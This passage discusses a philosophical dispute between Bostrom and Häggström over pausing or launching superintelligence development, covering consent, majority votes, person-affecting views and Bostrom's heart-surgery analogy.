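One objection is that a pause also binds people who never agreed to it. Someone who dies of cancer in the fourth year of a pause had no more say than someone killed by a launch that goes wrong. If a launch needs majority approval and a pause doesn't, the pause continues by default, however many people it harms. Even a vote might not protect the old and ill, because younger and healthier people could outvote them.

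Häggström's demand is easier to defend if a launch imposes a new danger while a pause leaves people with the dangers they already face. That argument depends on the disputed distinction between harming people and withholding benefits from them. He can also point out that extinction, unlike a pause, can't be reversed.

When a majority consents to a risk, it also exposes the minority that refused, along with children and future people, who can't vote. Consent is informed only if people know roughly how large the risk is, and forecasters' estimates differ by large factors. Still, organisers could ask people how much risk they would accept and for what benefits, without first settling the size of the actual risk. The answers would replace some of the guesses in these models about what people want.

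Bostrom answers that his analysis doesn't cover who should decide. In his comparison with heart surgery, the patient presumably makes the final choice, but working out the odds can still inform it. He also expects the process that actually sets the launch date to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so people may want to know whether to push for an earlier or later date.

He gives a similar answer to the complaint about future people. The person-affecting view might be one part of a more complex view, or one group in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories share the decision. He thinks the implications of each part are worth working out separately, as his earlier papers did for the view that future people count.

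Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation whenever someone challenges it. This is partly unfair, since the paper's title mentions existing people and the paper says that its models don't by themselves support any policy. But the paper also states without qualification that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery for a fatal condition. That comparison fits an individual, who will die anyway, but not humanity, which could outlive everyone now alive.
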